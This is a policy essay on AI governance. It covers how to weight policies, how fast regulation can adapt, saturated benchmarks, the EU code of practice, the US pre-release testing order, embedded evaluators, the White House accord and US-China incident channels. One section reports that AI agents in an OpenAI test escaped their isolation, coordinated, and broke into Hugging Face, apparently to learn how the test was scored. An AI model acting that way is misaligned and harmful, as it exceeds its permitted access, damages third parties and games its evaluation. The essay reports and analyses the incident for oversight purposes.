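Knowing the size of a risk would not settle what to do about it. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, applied a form of MCDA to policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures such as teaching digital literacy in schools or requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

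The researchers scored each package with

total = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support,

where α, β and γ are the weights. Members of the public had rated each measure for agreement and priority. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, from 1 to 3, and any one of them could veto a measure as unworkable or illegal. To estimate the reduction in harm, an AI model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and another rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. A search program kept the best packages, combined them and tried again.

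The best package depended heavily on the weights:

| Weight on harm, cost and public support | Measures in the package | Fall in severity, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |

These are averages over the three harms. Using eleven measures instead of one improved the result by less than half a point, and the researchers had judged some of the eleven unworkable. The package of three did slightly better than the package of five, so small differences in this column probably mean little.

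The packages are small partly because the formula adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public support. Every extra measure therefore raises a package's cost, and any measure less popular than the average lowers its support score. A formula that added up the support would favour larger packages. The estimates of harm are also weak evidence of what a law would achieve. The AI's ratings followed people's average ratings fairly well, but individual people hardly agreed with one another, and all of them were judging stories. Barnett and colleagues say that their method measures perceived harm, and they present the packages as a starting point for discussion.

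Choosing criteria can cause problems even before anyone weights them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a scoring tool for AI policies and interviews with 24 specialists about it. One specialist pointed out that the list of criteria mixed goals, such as national security and civil rights, with industrial policy, which is a means. The interviews also highlighted that no framework can be value-neutral, so users need to know which values the tool contains.

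Planners can try to avoid using probabilities by not weighting their scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) does this by counting the scenarios in which an emergency capability would meet certain conditions. One of its strategies, "insurance", counts only scenarios above the lowest severity level. But if planners list three versions of a cyberattack and one of a pandemic, protection against cyberattacks can score three points and protection against the pandemic only one.

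### Laws that take years and models that take months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) note that general-purpose models did not fit the original scheme, which sorted AI systems by use. Legislators could add a section on these models only because they were still negotiating the law. Reuel and Undheim argue that if the models had become popular after the law was in force, it might have been largely ineffective for them.

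Reuel and Undheim make the same criticism of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for systemic risk. Developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less computation, or train several models just below the threshold. Xavier adds that much recent progress has come from further training after the main phase and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. But Reuel and Undheim are wrong to say that the law has no provision for changing the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model that falls below it.

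Kolt and colleagues compare four other frameworks that are flexible in different ways and find that none specifies what information should lead to a change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary AI framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. US presidents can amend executive orders at will, and in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Rules that are this easy to change can also be abolished easily, even if nothing new has been learned about the risk. Planned adaptive regulation tries to prevent this by tying revisions to evidence.

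The European Union recently postponed some of its rules for AI. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The delay was based on how prepared companies and officials were, and nobody had to show that the systems were less dangerous than legislators had thought.

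The delay looks longer when set beside the speed of AI. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. If this continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 4) between reviews:

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
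| 1 year | 8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times |

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a regulator that reviews its rules every two years could write a rule for AI that does one-hour tasks and not revisit it until AI does 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work. During the 16-month delay for the first group of high-risk uses, task length would grow by a factor of 16. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but to review the whole law only by August 2029 and every four years after that.

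These factors depend heavily on how quickly task length doubles. If it doubled every seven months, closer to the average since 2019, it would grow about 11-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. Risk also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. An AI that writes software for 64 hours without help may pose little extra risk in a school, where the main danger could be unfair marking. The calculation matters most for rules that depend on what AI can do by itself, such as rules on how often a person must check its work.

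Progress also comes in jumps. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the best result at 80% success doubled in a day. A committee that met every quarter could have finished its review the week before and missed the change until its next one. Xavier therefore recommends that public institutions combine quarterly or half-yearly reviews with triggers agreed in advance. Under this scheme, which Xavier has not tested, the appearance of a certain ability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension.

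A trigger saves time because people debate the response in advance, but it can fail because they have to guess which ability will matter. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators free to respond to surprises. That freedom would also let a regulator under pressure do nothing, so there is a good case for using automatic triggers for dangers that people can already describe and discretion for the rest.

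Reuel and Undheim warn that frequent revision can lead to shallow oversight, uncertainty for companies and capture by industry. The danger of capture grows with every review that a small charity cannot afford to attend. A regulator could reduce the burden of reviews by keeping a rule's purpose fixed and reviewing only its technical parts, such as which tests a developer must run.

### When the tests no longer reach far enough

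A rule triggered by an AI's capability works only if regulators can measure that capability. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If a law required stricter security once the figure passed 40 hours, a regulator could not tell whether the strongest models had reached that threshold.

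METR can add longer tasks, but people must do them first to measure how long they take. Suppose it wanted 20 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, or 160 hours, and asked three people to do each one. That would take 9,600 hours, about five years for one person. At the present pace, METR would need tasks twice as long to test AI four months later.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning can also become too easy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, which the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them, when earlier models had managed 2%. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared even its hardest tier saturated. Once every leading model scores near 100% on a test, it can no longer measure further improvement. A threshold based on such a test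 can show that a model has crossed it, but not by how much.

One answer is to require stricter safeguards when a model scores too high for the test to show that it is below the limit. The developer would have to keep them in place until someone builds a better test, which gives developers a reason to pay for new tests. The rule would also cover some harmless models, especially if the test is only loosely related to the danger.

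Regulators can also track real-world AI incidents. Xavier cites OECD work on incidents reported in the news, which can give early warning of fraud or cyberattacks but also reflect what journalists find interesting. Incident counts have no maximum, unlike test scores. However, regulators learn of a danger this way only after it has begun to do harm, which is too late if the first incident is a catastrophe.

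### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues argue that in tightly connected systems, losses from waiting can multiply, while losses from acting early usually just add up. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing a border does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. They suggest, for instance, that regulators might tighten a safety standard after interim test results reveal a dangerous ability, rather than wait for the final ones.

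Suppose a regulator suspects that fraudsters have found a flaw in AI agents that pay companies' invoices. If the suspicion is right, the fraudsters steal €1 million in the first week, and the amount doubles every week. Restricting the agents stops the theft but costs businesses €5 million a week. The regulator can act after two weeks or wait for an investigation that ends after ten weeks. Acting early costs businesses €40 million over those eight weeks, but prevents €1,020 million in thefts if the suspicion is right. Early action is therefore worthwhile on average if the suspicion has more than about a 4% chance of being right.

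Now suppose the theft stays at €1 million a week. Waiting eight weeks then costs €8 million, and the restriction would be a mistake even if the regulator were certain of the flaw. The argument for early action depends on whether the harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues propose looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, which a regulator can often find out without a forecast. An agent linked to thousands of bank accounts warrants faster action than one that sorts a single company's post.

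Critics of precaution reply that it gives up the benefits of new technology, which can also grow. If AI improves through use, as IRGC expected of self-driving cars, a restriction delays every later improvement as well as the first, so the losses from acting early would multiply too. A mistaken rule can also outlast the fear that produced it, particularly if large companies have adapted to it and smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. A government that acted on every alarming forecast would have had to change course twice between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

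The dispute is sharpest over bans and long delays, and less serious over measures that cost little and produce evidence, such as requiring developers to report incidents or give outside evaluators access to their models. Xavier thinks public institutions should prepare for AI progress to slow, continue or accelerate, and these measures would be useful in all three cases. An expensive licensing scheme might be worth having only if progress accelerates. A government could still write the scheme, train staff and decide what would bring it into force in advance, because a regulator that starts hiring only after a warning may need a year to act.

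## Who governs AI together, and on what terms?

A regulator that relies on warnings about AI has to get most of them from the companies it regulates, because they run the models and keep the records. To judge whether such an arrangement is really shared, it helps to ask who takes part, who holds the information, who can block a decision, and what happens if a participant leaves. Hundreds of groups can attend a meeting and still have little influence if one company controls the evidence.

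### Writing the European code

The EU's AI Act left many details of the duties for general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. The European Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

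Participants did not all have the same access to the experts writing the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that AI developers had their own workshops with these experts. Most other participants could send written comments and vote on which questions they wanted answered at meetings. The experts had a good reason to meet the developers, who knew which tests were practical. But in a separate meeting, a company can call a duty unworkable without anyone there to defend it.

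Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. The drafting continued without it, and a campaign group that leaves loses its influence. Meta refused to sign the finished code, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that stays out loses only some convenience, because it must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies.

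The Commission and the member states made the final decision on whether the code was adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act. This strengthens its position in any later revision of the code, because companies that leave the talks are still bound by the Act.

### Thirty days before release

The United States has relied on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, so officials can look for cybersecurity dangers. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) and designs the tests with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

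Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials had wanted 14 days. German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the cut to pressure from AI companies. But Trump also objected to the draft because he feared it would weaken America's lead, so it is hard to say how much the companies' pressure mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order.

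Thirty days may be too short. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), Raul Brens Jr. notes that the government took about two months to organise its response to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws helped prompt the order. The agencies are also short of staff. CISA has shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had led the government's testing of AI models for security risks, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

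The tests and their results are classified. Secrecy makes sense for a list of unrepaired security flaws, but it leaves hospitals, banks and local governments to act on assessments they cannot check. Steven Tiell, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, also objects that the agencies can define a "covered" model in secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model escaped review because it was harmless or because the definition was written to exclude it.

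Under the order, the government has no power to stop a release. If the 30 days run out before officials finish their tests, or if they disagree with the developer about a flaw, the developer can apparently go ahead. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre calls for a mandatory review that can block dangerous models. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council prefers the voluntary scheme because he thinks licensing would slow American companies in their competition with China.

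The government soon showed that it could restrict access to models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came before the new testing process could have started. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards.

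This makes the scheme seem less voluntary. A company that declines to take part might face a sudden restriction, and a company that submits a model might give officials the evidence to impose one. A law that set out the tests, the possible outcomes and a right of appeal would give the government more formal power, but companies might fear it less than an official who can use export controls unpredictably.

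### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been putting through a cybersecurity test, had probably carried it out. OpenAI then let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and all three organisations published reports on 26 August.

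METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could detect the break-in from its own systems, but would have struggled to establish the motive without OpenAI's records.

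The breach also showed why outsiders need access before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to do such evaluations inside AI companies. But the reasoning is sound, because agents on a developer's own computers can do damage long before the public can use them.

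The inquiry depended on OpenAI agreeing to give the investigators access. In November California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, which incidents a company opens to outsiders could matter as much as what it shows them. Unlike an invited researcher, a court can compel a company to hand over records about the other incidents.

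OpenAI later fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside teams. This does not show that OpenAI fired him for helping them, but an inquiry that relies on a few knowledgeable employees can easily lose access to them. Aviation investigators are less vulnerable to this because the law gives them a right to evidence, regardless of who works at the manufacturer.

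### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Evaluators would be able to watch a model being trained and talk to the people training it, instead of seeing the model only when it is ready for release.

Anthropic began with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. OpenAI announced four evaluators in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing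 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. The arrangements vary considerably:

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks and safety practices | May publish without approval, after redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
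| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Test models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
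| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes |

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had offered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter employees who have noticed a problem and fear for their jobs.

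OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that nobody had yet set standards for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to explain the limits of its work in public.

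For a report on Anthropic, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, under an agreement that was separate from the embedded programme and came before it. This access enabled METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been a year before.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but argued that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic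 was, could not be expected to volunteer these findings.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. A few months earlier, METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, since methods that speed up research are among a company's most valuable secrets.

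Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one influenced the decision to redact. A government scientist with a duty of secrecy could read the full evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions, without giving competitors anything to copy.

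### Can a guest be a supervisor?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

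METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it free access to their models, which it also uses for other work. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

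Defenders can answer that an evaluator without legal powers is still better than none. An evaluator can also resign and explain why, which would embarrass a company that had advertised its openness. This threat works best while the public is paying attention and the company needs public trust. It would be much weaker if the company thought it had more to lose from a critical report than from the evaluator's departure.

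Financial auditing suggests a compromise in which companies pay for their evaluations but do not choose their evaluators. All developers could contribute to a fund, and a public body could use it to assign evaluators to companies for a fixed term. The evaluators would then lose nothing by publishing an unwelcome finding. METR and similar groups might object that public money comes with political pressure, so the law would also have to prevent a hostile minister from removing evaluators.

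### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight.

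After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Journalists and legislators can now check whether a company has missed a deadline, although the accord remains voluntary.

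Deciding what the auditors will check is harder. The signatories intend to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies would help write the rules by which their own auditors judge them. These meetings may also be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the standards itself after hearing from the companies.

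On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four senior officials. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the same companies. He may therefore have to take action against companies he must also cooperate with.

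A company that abandons the accord would break a promise to the president but not the law, though this president has shown that he has other ways to put pressure on companies. State laws are more durable than the accord. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluation nationwide.

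### Influence and expertise

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the influence of industry money on academic research, and nine the control of information. These numbers show which methods experts worry about, but don't measure how often the methods work or whether the resulting policies are worse.

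Documents from a single negotiation can provide better evidence. In 2023 Time magazine published a paper in which OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, one of its early models, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This does not prove that OpenAI changed the law, because other companies and some governments wanted much the same thing. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the American order presents the same problem, because the president and the companies were pushing in the same direction.

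Companies reply that policymakers need them because only they have the expertise and access. This is partly true. McCandlish points out that most research on the strongest models happens inside the companies, so outsiders find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A testing centre with 30 employees could hardly design a workable rule for training such models without asking the people who train them.

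But expertise is different from access. METR had enough expertise to find fault with Anthropic's public risk report once Anthropic let it see the data. Companies know more than anyone else partly because they decide who can see their records. Their greater access is therefore a reason to open the records to more people, and a weak reason to give companies a larger say.

### Asking the public

Ordinary citizens are missing from nearly all these arrangements. One attempt to involve them was a deliberative poll, which measures people's opinions before and after they study and discuss a subject. Meta commissioned it, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read balanced briefing material, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. A control group answered the surveys without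 joining the discussions.

The participants considered how AI chatbots should behave. Most thought a chatbot should be able to use past conversations to improve its answers and could act like a human being, as long as users knew about both. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it had not promised to follow them. The majority also favoured features that a chatbot company would probably want anyway, so if Meta later introduced them, nobody could tell whether the participants had influenced the decision.

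A project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had a more visible effect. In 2023 they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, though without a group discussion. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most popular principles and found it less biased than a comparison model on nine social dimensions such as age and disability. In 2024 the company added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

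This result is real but small, and Anthropic decided which principle to adopt. Both companies also asked about the behaviour of a product they had already decided to build. A government could ask a random group of citizens a more consequential question, such as how much extra risk of cyberattacks they would accept in return for faster medical research, and commit to answering their recommendations in public. The participants would need evidence on both the risk and the benefit, which again would come largely from the companies.

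### Can rivals share warnings?

The United States and China have much less reason to trust each other than a regulator and a company in the same country do. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American name for the dialogue was "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

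The American and Chinese governments can each withhold information or stop talking, and earlier contacts between them were fragile. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but regular meetings did not follow. Military channels between them are meant for crises, yet China suspended several in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

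An incident channel requires less trust than a treaty to limit AI, because neither side has to reveal how its models work or slow their development. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network by accident, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might retaliate. An early warning that the agents had escaped from a test could prevent retaliation, and China would want the same chance to explain if its own agents caused an accident.

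The American government could send that warning only if it knew about the accident. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents as the likely source, and the victim had already disclosed the attack by then. A channel between governments therefore depends on domestic rules that require companies to detect and report such incidents quickly. Chinese officials would also have to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The two sides could agree in advance on which records to exchange after an incident, such as the times and targets of the agents' actions, so that each could check the other's account against its own evidence.
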